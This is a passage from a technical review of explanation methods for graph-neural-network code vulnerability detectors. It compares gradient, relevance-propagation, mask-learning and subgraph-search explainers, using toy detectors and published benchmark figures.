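with $w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma\max(0,w)$. The setting $\gamma \ge 0$ favours positive weights, which makes the scores less erratic. With $\gamma = 0$, the method becomes a version of gradient times input for walks.

The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. Three nodes in a chain have 17 walks in a two-layer network and 3,363 in an eight-layer one. With ReVeal's eight rounds, a graph of median size would have about 47 million walks if every node sent messages to itself and to 3.4 others, the average for that graph. The basic procedure needs a separate pass for each walk. Ganz and colleagues used a sample of walks, so their results varied with the sample. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*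 (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) reduces the growth in computation from exponential to polynomial by searching only for the highest-scoring walks. The search is exact for walks between neurons but approximate for walks between nodes, the ones that correspond to code.

The average times per graph that Ganz and colleagues measured on ReVeal show what each method costs:

| Method | What the user has to choose | Seconds per graph |
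|---|---|---|
| Gradient | nothing | 0.16 |
| Gradient times input | nothing, but the baseline is implicitly zero | 0.16 |
| GradCAM | which layer to use | 0.16 |
| CAM | nothing | 0.17 |
| LRP | propagation rule | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | noise level, number of copies | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | baseline, number of steps | 2.52 |
| GNN-LRP | propagation rule, sample of walks | 33.01 |

Even GNN-LRP is fast enough for a developer examining one suspicious function. At this rate, though, it would take almost four days to explain 10,000 functions, while GradCAM would take less than half an hour.

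### Saturation

The gradients in the toy detector are zero because the score is saturated. The evidence is more than sufficient, so small changes no longer affect the score. Masking one line at a time fails for the same reason.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were designed to address saturation, and both handle the toy detector correctly. Sources disagree about whether LRP also addresses saturation. Smilkov and colleagues and Sundararajan and colleagues list it among the methods that do. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that its original rules amount to gradient times input, apart from a scaling factor and adjustments for numerical stability. The toy detector supports their point. Its hidden neuron $\max(0,z)$ is 0 when both calls are present, so it receives no relevance to pass on. All the relevance goes to the constant 1 in the formula, and both calls score zero.

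Saturation in the final softmax is less harmful. With two classes, the gradient of the predicted probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the score before the softmax, a factor of 0.09 for $p = 0.9$ and about 0.001 for $p = 0.999$. This factor shrinks the gradients of all nodes equally, so the ranking of lines within a function stays the same, but scores from different functions become even harder to compare. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the score before the softmax, which avoids the problem.

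Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that saturation was uncommon in a test on handwritten digits, because integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input. Saturation could be more common in code, because one function can contain several unsafe calls that each give a detector enough evidence.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT avoid saturation by comparing the input with a baseline, so their scores depend on which baseline is chosen. Suppose the baseline for the toy detector is 0 for $x_4$ but 0.5 for $x_5$, because a vector meant to be neutral resembles the second call. Integrated gradients then gives line 4 a score of 0.33 and line 5 a score of 0.17, although the detector treats the two calls identically.

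For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, which is a valid input with nothing in it. Ganz and colleagues set all node features to zero to get a very low prediction score, but no program produces this baseline because an all-zero vector is not the embedding of any statement. They also keep the edges, so the baseline has the same shape as the original function's graph. If the shape alone affects the detector's score, for example because larger graphs score higher, that effect is present at both ends of the path and does not appear in the node scores.

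Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the zero vector isn't a valid input for text networks either, but they defend using it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero the natural limit of unimportance. That argument is weaker for a detector such as ReVeal, whose code vectors come from word2vec. Word2vec learns from which tokens occur together and has no information about vulnerabilities, so there is no obvious reason why a short vector should mean "irrelevant to security".

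Another response is to average over many baselines. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes two such methods: expected gradients, which extends integrated gradients, and DeepSHAP, which extends DeepLIFT. The scores then explain how the prediction differs from the average prediction for the chosen baselines. Shrikumar and colleagues similarly used shuffled versions of each DNA sequence as references. They suggest that users choose a reference by asking what they want to measure differences against. For a vulnerable function, the best reference would often be its repaired version. However, repairs add and delete statements, so the two graphs rarely match node for node, and a repaired version is not available for a newly discovered flaw.

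Defenders of integrated gradients also cite proofs that it is the only method with certain desirable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. On a code graph, the straight path from zero runs through vectors such as 30% or 70% of a statement's embedding, which the detector never saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues raise much the same concern about Shapley-based methods, which evaluate the network on mixtures of the input and the baseline.

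Gradient times input has the same issue because it implicitly uses a baseline of zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black has the value 0 in an image, a black ball on a white background never shows up in the explanation. The problem is more serious in code when the flaw is a missing statement, such as a bounds check. The missing check has no node, and therefore no vector to multiply, so the method can only assign relevance to nearby statements.

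### Edges without scores

A gradient with respect to node features gives edges no attribution, although a flaw often lies in the relation between two statements. Suppose a detector scores `duplicate` by multiplying three numbers, representing the call to `malloc`, the call to `strcpy` and the data-flow edge between them. All three are 1, so the score is 1. With a baseline of zero node features, integrated gradients attributes 0.5 to each call and nothing to the edge, although deleting the edge would reduce the score to 0, as deleting either call would.

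Schnake and colleagues trace the problem to how a graph network uses its input. The node features enter only at the first layer, while the edges take part in every round of message passing. A method that scores only the features cannot show whether a node matters by itself or because of its connections.

Several methods do score edges. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, scoring features of atom pairs as well as atoms. For one molecule, bonded pairs accounted for 46% of the prediction and unbonded pairs for −3%. In the toy product for `duplicate`, if the path also raises the edge from 0 to 1, both calls and the edge receive a third each. *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers* (2019) scores an edge by the relevance that LRP carries across it from one layer to the next.

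GNN-LRP gives the most detailed explanation because it scores walks through the graph, and a walk can show that relevance passed from the allocation to the copy. Schnake and colleagues tested it on a network that judges the sentiment of sentences from their grammatical structure. They removed words in an order meant to change the output as little as possible. The average change was 20.1 with GNN-LRP, 21.2 with node scores from LRP and 22.9 with a random order. GNN-LRP may have done better because sentiment depends on combinations of words, such as a negation and the word it negates.

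Converting walk scores to line scores may lose most of this advantage. Schnake and colleagues show that adding up the scores of the walks that start at each node gives the same node scores as the simpler method without walks. An explanation that uses GNN-LRP in this way computes scores for millions of walks and then discards the extra information they provide.

The missing edge scores matter less to developers than to researchers who want to know what kind of relation a detector relies on. In the `duplicate` example, the node scores point to lines 3 and 4, which is what a developer needs, but they don't show that the detector reacted to the pair. Ganz and colleagues derived edge scores from SmoothGrad's node scores on BGNN4VD, the Java detector, and found high relevance only on syntax edges, in both vulnerable and safe code. PGExplainer, which scores edges directly, gave more weight to other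 edge types. The difference may reflect the derivation, which takes the harmonic mean of the scores at an edge's two ends, as much as the detector.

### Mixing in deep networks

CAM and GradCAM use the node vectors from the last layer, which contain information from many other nodes. Consider three nodes of `store`: the call on line 4, the `if`, and the call on line 5. Control-dependence edges connect the `if` to each call. Suppose the detector depends on a single feature, the use of buffer `a`, which is 1 for the call on line 4 and 0 for the other two nodes. Each layer replaces every node's value with the average of that value and its neighbours' values, and the readout adds up the results.

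| | Line 4 | `if` | Line 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 layer | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| After 2 layers | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| After 6 layers | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

After six layers, GradCAM would score all three nodes almost equally, even though the whole score comes from line 4. Node vectors converge towards a common value, an effect called oversmoothing.

Ganz and colleagues measured oversmoothing in detectors using the average distance between node vectors. It was 1.0 for ReVeal, 0.88 for BGNN4VD and 0.21 for Devign, whose gated network they had replaced with six graph convolutional layers. They used oversmoothing to explain the poor results of PGExplainer, which predicts the importance of an edge from the vectors at its two ends. The same reasoning applies to GradCAM, though they did not make that argument. Oversmoothing can't fully explain PGExplainer's results,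 because PGExplainer did no better than random scores on ReVeal, where the vectors were furthest apart.

Statements can have distinct vectors that still contain information from other statements. After two layers in the example, the three values are easy to tell apart, but the 0.28 at the `if` and the 0.17 at line 5 both come from line 4. A large distance between vectors therefore rules out oversmoothing but not mixing.

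Ganz and colleagues defend GradCAM by noting that the late layers combine more of the relevant information. A node in those layers can represent a pattern that spans several statements, which no input vector does. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, reports that Pope and colleagues found GradCAM the most suitable of the methods they compared for graphs of moderate size. Some mixing of information between nodes does little harm if the aim is to find a suspicious region rather than an exact line.

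Scoring the input vectors instead can identify the exact line. In the three-node example, gradient times input assigns the entire score of 0.86 to line 4 and zero to the other two nodes. But this requires computing the gradient through every layer, and gradients become noisy in deep networks.

### Noise

Gradient explanations of images often highlight scattered pixels with no apparent meaning. Smilkov and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The network may actually use those pixels, in which case the explanation is accurate. Alternatively, the gradient may fluctuate sharply between inputs that look identical, in which case its value at any one point means little. Smilkov and colleagues show such fluctuations for an image network and use SmoothGrad to average them out.

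The evidence that SmoothGrad helps is mainly visual. In a sample of 200 images, its results looked more coherent to the researchers than those of plain or integrated gradients. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 noisy copies helped little further. However, a tidier picture does not necessarily reflect the model more faithfully, as the two possible reasons for the scattered pixels imply.

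SmoothGrad can also introduce noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some of the noisy copies of the input fall outside the range of valid inputs. It measures the resulting noise by the probability of drawing such a copy, and reports values of up to 12.6%. The problem is more basic for code than for images, because adding a little noise to a word2vec vector usually produces a vector that matches no token, whereas a slightly noisy image is still an image. SmoothGrad on a code graph therefore averages the detector's behaviour mostly over inputs that it can never receive.

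LRP reduces noise through its propagation rule, which can give positive weights more influence. Schnake and colleagues compared GNN-LRP with the version that uses plain gradients on a deep image network, again removing the parts that should matter least, so a smaller change in the output is better. The output changed by 6.1 on average with GNN-LRP, 7.8 with gradients and 11.5 with a random order. GNN-LRP clearly did better, but the user has to set the rule's parameter $\gamma$, and Schnake and colleagues used different values for different layers.

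### Cancellation

Positive and negative contributions can cancel out inside a single neuron. For example, a neuron in a detector might compute $\max(0, d - 2c)$, where $d$ is 1 if the function copies memory unsafely and $c$ is 1 if it checks the length first. When both are 1, the neuron outputs 0. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all assign zero to both statements, because the neuron is inactive at the input and all along the path from a zero baseline. The explanation would suggest that neither statement mattered, even though the copy would have activated the neuron without the check.

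Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule to DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, for such cases. It separates positive from negative contributions and averages the effect each has alone with the effect it has when the other is already present. In the example, the copy alone raises the output from 0 to 1 but has no effect once the check is present, so its average is 0.5. The check has no effect alone but lowers the output from 1 to 0 once the copy is present, so its average is −0.5. The two averages still sum to zero, but the explanation now shows both statements.

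RevealCancel can also bring out noise that a neuron had rightly suppressed. In tests on simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noise by using RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers. A graph detector would need a similar choice of rule for its message-passing layers and its classifier.

Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and excitation backpropagation similarly follows only positive weights. This produces cleaner lists of suspicious lines because negative contributions cannot cancel positive ones. But a bounds check that lowers the score disappears from the explanation, so a developer cannot see why the detector classified one copy of the code as safe and another as dangerous.

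### Networks that explain themselves

All the methods so far try to explain a network that nobody designed to be explained. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, change the network instead. They replace its usual layers with units that compute

$$u(x) = |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}\;\hat{w}^\top x$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a learned weight vector of length 1 and $\cos(x,\hat{w})$ measures how closely the input points in the same direction. For any given input, the first factor is simply a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the input's components. Adding up neighbours' vectors preserves this property, and so does stacking layers. The score of the whole network is therefore a sum over nodes,

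$$f(G) = \sum_v W_v(G)\,x_v,$$

with weights $W_v(G)$ that depend on the input graph. Each term is a node's score. There is no baseline to choose and no noise level to set, and the terms add up to the prediction exactly.

A network of ordinary $\max(0,\cdot)$ units without constant terms also has an exact sum, which gradient times input recovers. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that such networks allow a similar rewriting, but argue that the weights in a B-cos network are easier to interpret. A B-cos unit responds strongly only when its weights line up with the input, so training pushes the weights towards the patterns that the network detects. The setting $B$ controls the strength of this pressure. The units are linear when $B = 1$, and Groß and colleagues recommend $B = 2$.

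A node's term also doesn't show how much the score would fall without that node. Take one unit with $B = 2$, equal weights for the two calls in `store`, and inputs $x_4 = x_5 = 1$. The output is 1.41, and each call contributes 0.71. Without line 5, the input no longer points in the same direction as the weights, so the output drops to 0.5, a fall of 0.91 rather than 0.71. The sum accurately describes the calculation for this input, but the weights in it change when the code changes.

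Groß and colleagues tested the explanations on three datasets in which they knew which nodes determined the correct class. They compared these nodes with an equal number of top-ranked nodes, dividing the number of nodes in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Dataset | B-cos | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs with an added motif | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
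| Molecules with an added ring | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

These results measure agreement with the known answer, and the comparison changes the network as well as the explainer. B-cos networks may score higher partly because they learned to rely on the right nodes. That would be just as welcome to a developer, but it wouldn't be evidence that integrated gradients misdescribed the ordinary networks. The B-cos explanations took about a millisecond per graph, compared with 61 to 78 milliseconds for integrated gradients.

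The B-cos networks lowered the F1 score on two datasets of chemical compounds, from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73. The score stayed at 0.69 on a task of finding patterns in random graphs, and both kinds of network scored perfectly on two of the three datasets in the table. On handwritten digits the B-cos network did better, with 0.93, although the paper gives the ordinary network's score as 0.86 in one place and about 0.9 in another. A loss of six to eight points would matter for vulnerability detection, where detectors already perform poorly on real projects.

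None of the paper's datasets consists of code. Applying the method to vulnerability detection would require training new detectors, because it cannot explain existing ones. The graph convolutional networks in IVDetect and DeepWuKong are the closest fit, since they combine neighbours by summation. Adapting Devign and ReVeal would require removing their gated units, as well as Devign's max-pooling. B-cos networks assign contributions only to nodes and their features, so the data-flow edge between `malloc` and `strcpy` in `duplicate` would still have no score of its own.

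## Mask-learning and subgraph-search methods

Most gradient methods leave edges without scores. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges by learning a mask, which gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that weakens the messages passing along it. SubgraphX removes nodes one at a time and scores the connected pieces that remain. Learning a mask still requires gradients from inside the network, but SubgraphX needs only the detector's output on graphs with parts blanked out. SubgraphX would therefore not work on a service that accepts only source code.

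### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, define the best explanation as the small subgraph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the network's prediction $Y$. Leaving out the part that concerns node features, the objective is

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. The trained network is fixed, so the first term is a constant. Maximising mutual information therefore means finding the subgraph on which the network is most certain.

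This objective doesn't specify which class the network should be certain of. If a detector gives `duplicate` a 0.9 probability of being vulnerable, the entropy is 0.33. A subgraph with a probability of 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.06, so it would count as a better explanation even though the prediction has changed to "safe". The loss that Ying and colleagues minimise in practice avoids this problem because it is defined for the predicted class.

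A graph with 1,132 edges, the median for ReVeal, has $2^{1132}$ possible sets of edges, far too many to check. GNNExplainer searches among partial edges instead:

1. Give every edge a random mask value between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply each edge by its mask value and run the detector on the result.
3. Calculate the loss and its gradient with respect to the mask.
4. Adjust the mask slightly to lower the loss, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 to 300 rounds.
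5. Remove the edges with low values and return the rest.

The detector's own weights never change, and the procedure starts afresh for every function. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write out the loss that most implementations use. In slightly adapted notation, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\log P(\hat{y} \mid A \odot m) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{e} m_e \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_{e} h(m_e)$$

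$$h(m) = -m\log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the detector's prediction and $A \odot m$ is the graph with its edges weighted by the mask. The second term penalises the size of the mask. The third term is highest when a mask value is 0.5, so it pushes mask values towards 0 or 1.

The step from mutual information to this loss is an approximation. It replaces an average over many random subgraphs with one averaged graph, which is justified only if the objective is convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the objective isn't convex for neural networks, and defend the method by its results.

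He, Rafiey and colleagues show that, under the prediction term, the best mask value for an edge is 1 if strengthening the edge always raises the score of the predicted class, and 0 if strengthening it always lowers the score. In their experiments, the direction of an edge's effect stayed the same surprisingly often. An edge from a bounds check that lowers the vulnerability score therefore gets a mask value of 0, the same value that the size penalty gives to an irrelevant edge. Running GNNExplainer again with "safe" as the target class would highlight the bounds check.

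Edge masks can also miss a node that affects the prediction through its own features. When a network classifies a single node, other nodes can influence the result only through edges. A vulnerability detector combines the vectors of all nodes, so a `strcpy` node still counts after it has lost every edge. A detector that flags any function containing such a node would make the same prediction with all edges masked. The size penalty would then push every mask value towards 0, and the final ranking would reveal little about the detector. GNNExplainer can also mask node features, but it masks the same components in every node, so the feature mask can't single out a statement.

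### Redundant evidence and starting values

The toy detector for `store`, $f = \min(1, x_4 + x_5)$, gives a score of 1 if either of the two calls to `strcpy` is present. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose mask values $m_4$ and $m_5$ multiply $x_4$ and $x_5$ directly, as if each call reached the readout along one edge. With both calls present, the score is then $\min(1, m_4 + m_5)$.

If $\alpha$ is below 1, raising either value while $m_4 + m_5$ is below 1 reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds to the size penalty. Once the sum exceeds 1, raising a value only adds to the penalty. The total loss is therefore lowest when $m_4 + m_5 = 1$, and every such pair has the same loss, $\alpha$, whether line 4 gets 1 and line 5 gets 0, the reverse, or each gets 0.5.

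Here, gradient descent changes both mask values by the same amount, so the call that starts higher stays higher. An entropy penalty makes the outcome more decisive but no less arbitrary. The table uses $\alpha = 0.005$, the value in Ying and colleagues' experiments, and $\beta = 1$.

| Starting values ($m_4$, $m_5$) | Result with size penalty only | Result with both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 0 |
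| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0, 1 |
| 0.8, 0.7 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 1 |

In the last row, the entropy penalty pushes both values up to 1 and keeps them there. This result is the worst of the three by GNNExplainer's own criterion, with a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.005, but the best for a developer because both lines overflow.

Line 4 is a sufficient set because its call alone preserves the verdict. It is not a necessary set, because removing line 4 but keeping line 5 leaves the score at 1. GNNExplainer's loss doesn't measure what happens when the highlighted edges are removed, unlike explainers that look for changes that reverse the verdict.

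In real networks, too, the same prediction can have several explanations. *Zorro* (2021), which presents an explainer for node classifiers, reports that about half of 300 nodes had between two and ten explanations with no elements in common, each of which preserved the prediction to the required degree. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) compares three runs of each explainer on the same network. GNNExplainer was the least stable, with a Jaccard index of about 0.5 between runs, the same overlap as two sets of six edges that share four. The quality of the explanations hardly changed, so the variation doesn't prove that any one run's explanation of the network was wrong. But a developer who sees only one run may repair line 4 and leave line 5 as it is.

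One remedy, from *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), is to add a loss term that aligns the network's internal vectors for the masked graph with those for the original. In the toy detector, the sum before the cap is 2 for the full function but 1 for any mask with $m_4 + m_5 = 1$. Matching the original sum requires keeping both calls, which removes the choice between them.

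The experiments compared the top six edges from repeated runs and counted mismatches. On artificial graphs, alignment cut GNNExplainer's average from 4.39 mismatches to 2.21 and PGExplainer's from 1.38 to 0.13. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), an extended version of the work, reports a proportionally smaller improvement on molecules, where GNNExplainer's average fell from 4.78 mismatches to 3.85 and PGExplainer's fell from 3.42 to 1.15. In principle, alignment can also reward the explainer for keeping edges that had no effect on the classifier's output, because the internal vectors it preserves can contain information that the classifier doesn't use.

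### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer learns a separate mask for every graph. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train one small network that predicts the masks for all graphs. For an edge between nodes $j$ and $k$, its input is the detector's final vectors for the two nodes, $z_j$ and $z_k$, placed end to end:

$$\omega_{jk} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_j; z_k])$$

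A high $\omega_{jk}$ means that the edge is likely to belong to the explanation. During training, PGExplainer turns this score into a random mask value by drawing a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1:

$$m_{jk} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon) + \omega_{jk}}{\tau}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close that value comes to 0 or 1. To train the small network, PGExplainer runs the detector on several masked versions of each training graph, compares the predictions with the original ones, and adjusts the network's weights. The loss includes size and entropy penalties like GNNExplainer's. After training, PGExplainer can score the edges of a new graph without further optimisation.

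Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. It was also better at ranking the edges of known patterns above other edges, by up to 24.7% on tasks that classify whole graphs.

Sharing one network reduces the influence of starting values. The two calls in `store` do the same thing to different variables, so their vectors are probably similar and PGExplainer would give their edges similar scores. But it decides on each edge independently, so it can't represent "one call or the other". If it kept each call with a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the sampled graphs would contain neither, and training would raise both scores, which is good for a developer who wants to see both overflows.

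Similar vectors become a problem when they belong to statements with different roles. In the earlier example of a network that averages neighbouring values, only the call on line 4 affected the score. After six layers, PGExplainer would receive 0.29 and 0.29 for the edge from the `if` to line 4, and 0.29 and 0.28 for the edge to line 5, so the two edges would be almost indistinguishable. Ganz and colleagues suggest using vectors from earlier layers. After one layer, the values are 0.33 and 0.50 for line 4, and 0.33 and 0 for line 5, which are easy to tell apart. But early vectors contain less of the context that makes a copy dangerous.

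### SubgraphX

High-scoring edges may be scattered across the graph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) argues that connected subgraphs are easier to understand, and its method, SubgraphX, considers only those.

It explores them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method of trying out sequences of choices and returning more often to those that have worked well. The search starts from the whole graph. Each step removes one node and its edges, and if the graph falls apart, only the largest piece remains. This continues until the piece is small enough. At each step, SubgraphX chooses the removal $a$ with the highest value of

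$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

where $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph that the removal leaves, $Q(a)$ is the average score of the final pieces reached through it so far, and $C(a)$ is how often the search has chosen it. The second term favours removals that the search has rarely tried. After 20 passes, SubgraphX returns the highest-scoring final piece.

The score is a Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a gain fairly among players. The candidate subgraph $G_i$ counts as one player and every other node as another. With $P$ as the set of all players, the value is

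$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value is the average increase in the detector's score when the candidate joins a group $S$ of other nodes. In the toy detector, adding line 4 raises the score by 1 if line 5 is absent and leaves it unchanged if line 5 is present, so line 4 has a Shapley value of 0.5. Line 5 also gets 0.5, and a candidate that contains both lines gets 1. SubgraphX therefore finds redundant evidence that masking one line at a time would miss.

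Because SubgraphX must return a connected subgraph, it can include harmless lines or leave out vulnerable ones. In the three-node graph for `store`, only the `if` on line 3 links the two calls. With a limit of three nodes, SubgraphX returns lines 3, 4 and 5, including the harmless condition. With a limit of two, it has to leave out one overflow. Chance would decide which one, because Yuan and colleagues estimate each Shapley value from 100 random groups, which gives the value of 0.5 a standard error of 0.05.

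Repeated runs can measure this kind of noise. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) measures the spread between seeds for a different tree-search explainer, using 20 graphs from each dataset. Its main comparison plots single runs.

Yuan and colleagues compared the explainers on 50 molecules with an average of 25 nodes. Fidelity here is how much the prediction falls when the highlighted part is removed.

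| Method | Seconds per graph | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 seconds of training | 0.18 |

SubgraphX leads partly because its objective is close to what this test measures. It scores each candidate subgraph by a Shapley value, which includes the effect of removing the candidate while keeping the other nodes. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer instead select edges that preserve the prediction when kept.

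Code graphs are much larger than these molecules. SubgraphX removes one node at a time, so it would need 300 steps to reduce a median ReVeal graph from 333 nodes to 33. With Yuan and colleagues' settings of 12 possible removals per step and 100 samples per removal, each requiring two runs of the detector, a single pass of the search would take 720,000 runs. To save time, they count only nodes within $L$ edges of the candidate as players, where $L$ is the number of layers. ReVeal has eight rounds of message passing, so that region may include most of the function.

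The choice of which 12 removals to consider also affects speed and fidelity. When Yuan and colleagues considered removing the nodes with the fewest edges, the search took 107 seconds and reached a fidelity of 0.66. With the most connected nodes, it took 22 seconds and reached 0.61. They used the slower option for most experiments. In a syntax tree, this option would tend to remove variables and constants first and keep the nodes that span whole blocks, which are the least useful for finding a line.

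### Partial edges and actual removal

A mask with fractional edge values can preserve the detector's score, but the score can drop when the explainer turns those values into a final selection of edges. In the toy detector, a mask with 0.5 for both calls gives a score of 1. If GNNExplainer then removes every edge with a value of 0.5 or less, both calls disappear and the score drops to 0.

The entropy penalty makes such results less likely for GNNExplainer by pushing mask values towards 0 or 1. In PGExplainer, the mask values depend heavily on the temperature, which Luo and colleagues lower from 5 to 2 during training. For an edge with $\omega_{jk} = 0$, 80% of the mask values lie between 0.39 and 0.61 at the start and between 0.25 and 0.75 at the end. PGExplainer therefore learns mostly from graphs in which such an edge is partly present, although its users will either keep the edge or remove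 it. Luo and colleagues found that fairly high temperatures worked well and warn that low ones can hinder training.

Running the detector once more on the final subgraph would show whether the detector still reaches the same verdict. This would take almost no compute compared with hundreds of rounds of optimisation.

SubgraphX never uses partial edges, but it leaves a node out of a group by setting the node's features to zero and keeping its edges, so its scores don't measure the effect of actually removing the node. Yuan and colleagues chose this method because graph networks are very sensitive to changes in structure. Because the edges stay in place, any effect of the graph's shape cancels out, as it does in integrated gradients with a baseline of zero features.

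### Graphs that match no program

No program has half a data-flow edge. Training shapes the detector's output only on graphs of real code, so its output on a masked graph can be almost anything. A second toy detector shows why this matters:

$$g = x_4 + x_5 - x_4 x_5$$

$g$ and $f$ give the same score when each call is either present or absent, but with a mask value of 0.5 for each call, $f$ is 1 and $g$ is 0.75. Every mask with $m_4 + m_5 = 1$ is equally good for $f$, whereas with a small size penalty, the best masks for $g$ keep one call completely and drop the other. GNNExplainer could therefore give different explanations for two detectors that agree on every real program.

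Removing edges completely doesn't solve the problem. If an explainer keeps only the data-flow edge from `malloc` to `strcpy` in `duplicate`, the remaining graph has no declaration of `out` and no return statement. The detector might give it a low score just because it is small. A graph detector that favoured long functions, like the code models that Bian and colleagues tested, would give a low score to every short explanation, whichever statements it contained. Conversely, GNNExplainer has more than a thousand mask values to adjust, so it may find a combination of partial edges that produces a high score for reasons unrelated to the original verdict.

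*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) measures how far subgraphs depart from the original graphs in the network's internal vectors. The test used explanations known to be correct, but both they and what remained of the graphs without them showed clear shifts, so even a perfect explanation can be an off-distribution graph. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats the shift as a confounder, because the prediction may change due to either the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

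Several researchers have tried to complete the subgraph before giving it to the network. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes an earlier method, MixupExplainer, which joins the explanation to an unimportant part of a different graph. The paper's own method, ProxyExplainer, uses graph autoencoders (networks that learn to reconstruct graphs) to generate a new graph that preserves the explanation and resembles the training data.

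Both ideas are harder to apply to code. If MixupExplainer joined the `malloc` and `strcpy` statements of `duplicate` to part of another function, the result could use undeclared variables. An autoencoder could produce a graph that has typical node vectors and a typical number of edges but corresponds to no program. Completing the graph also affects what the explainer measures, because the added statements might contain a bounds check or another unsafe call.

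Shortening the source code avoids some of these difficulties. Chu and colleagues mention two studies that simplify a program step by step while preserving the model's prediction. Such an explainer could use a compiler to reject invalid versions. The remaining programs would be valid, but they might still be unlike ordinary code.

### Penalty weights

The size penalty determines how much an edge must contribute to stay in the explanation. With $\alpha = 0.005$, GNNExplainer keeps an edge only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than 0.005. Suppose a detector's evidence is spread evenly over 1,132 edges, each lowering the loss by 0.002. GNNExplainer would drop them all, even though removing them would reduce the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.09. The same setting works well if a few edges contain most of the evidence.

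Ying and colleagues used one set of weights for all their experiments and note that their computation graphs had fewer than 100 nodes. Luo and colleagues set the size weight for PGExplainer ten times higher, at 0.05, with an entropy weight of 1. They report that PGExplainer performed competitively without either penalty on all their artificial datasets except one, for which the entropy penalty was important.

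Users also choose how many elements to return. In *Controllable GNN Explanations*, raising this number from 6 to 12 increased GNNExplainer's fidelity on a set of molecules from 0.218 to 0.322. A comparison between explainers therefore needs explanations of similar size.

### Edges that act together

A flaw can depend on several edges at once, but a list of edge scores doesn't show which ones act together. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nitro group in a molecule, whose effect on the prediction is larger than the sum of its bonds' separate effects. Similarly, deleting either of the two calls in `store` alone doesn't change the toy detector's score, but deleting both changes it by 1.

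Chen and colleagues criticise earlier explainers for altering one edge at a time. That criticism doesn't quite apply to GNNExplainer, which adjusts all its mask values together but still outputs a separate number for each edge.

SeeExplainer groups the nodes before it queries the network. It takes the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most edges as centres, where $n$ is the number of nodes, and assigns every other node to a centre by spreading outwards along the edges. It then splits a group in two if the ratios of edges to nodes in the two parts add up to more than the ratio in the whole group. Finally, it deletes each group, and each edge between groups, and measures how far the prediction falls. The explanation contains the groups and edges whose deletion has a larger effect than deleting the average single edge.

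SeeExplainer scored highest on all ten datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks, with both types of graph network tested. The score is the drop in the prediction when the explanation is removed, minus the drop when only the explanation is kept. On one molecule dataset with one type of network, SeeExplainer scored 64.2, PGExplainer 18.3 and GNNExplainer 1.1. SeeExplainer's score dropped to 11.5 without the groups and to 16.1 without the edges between them.

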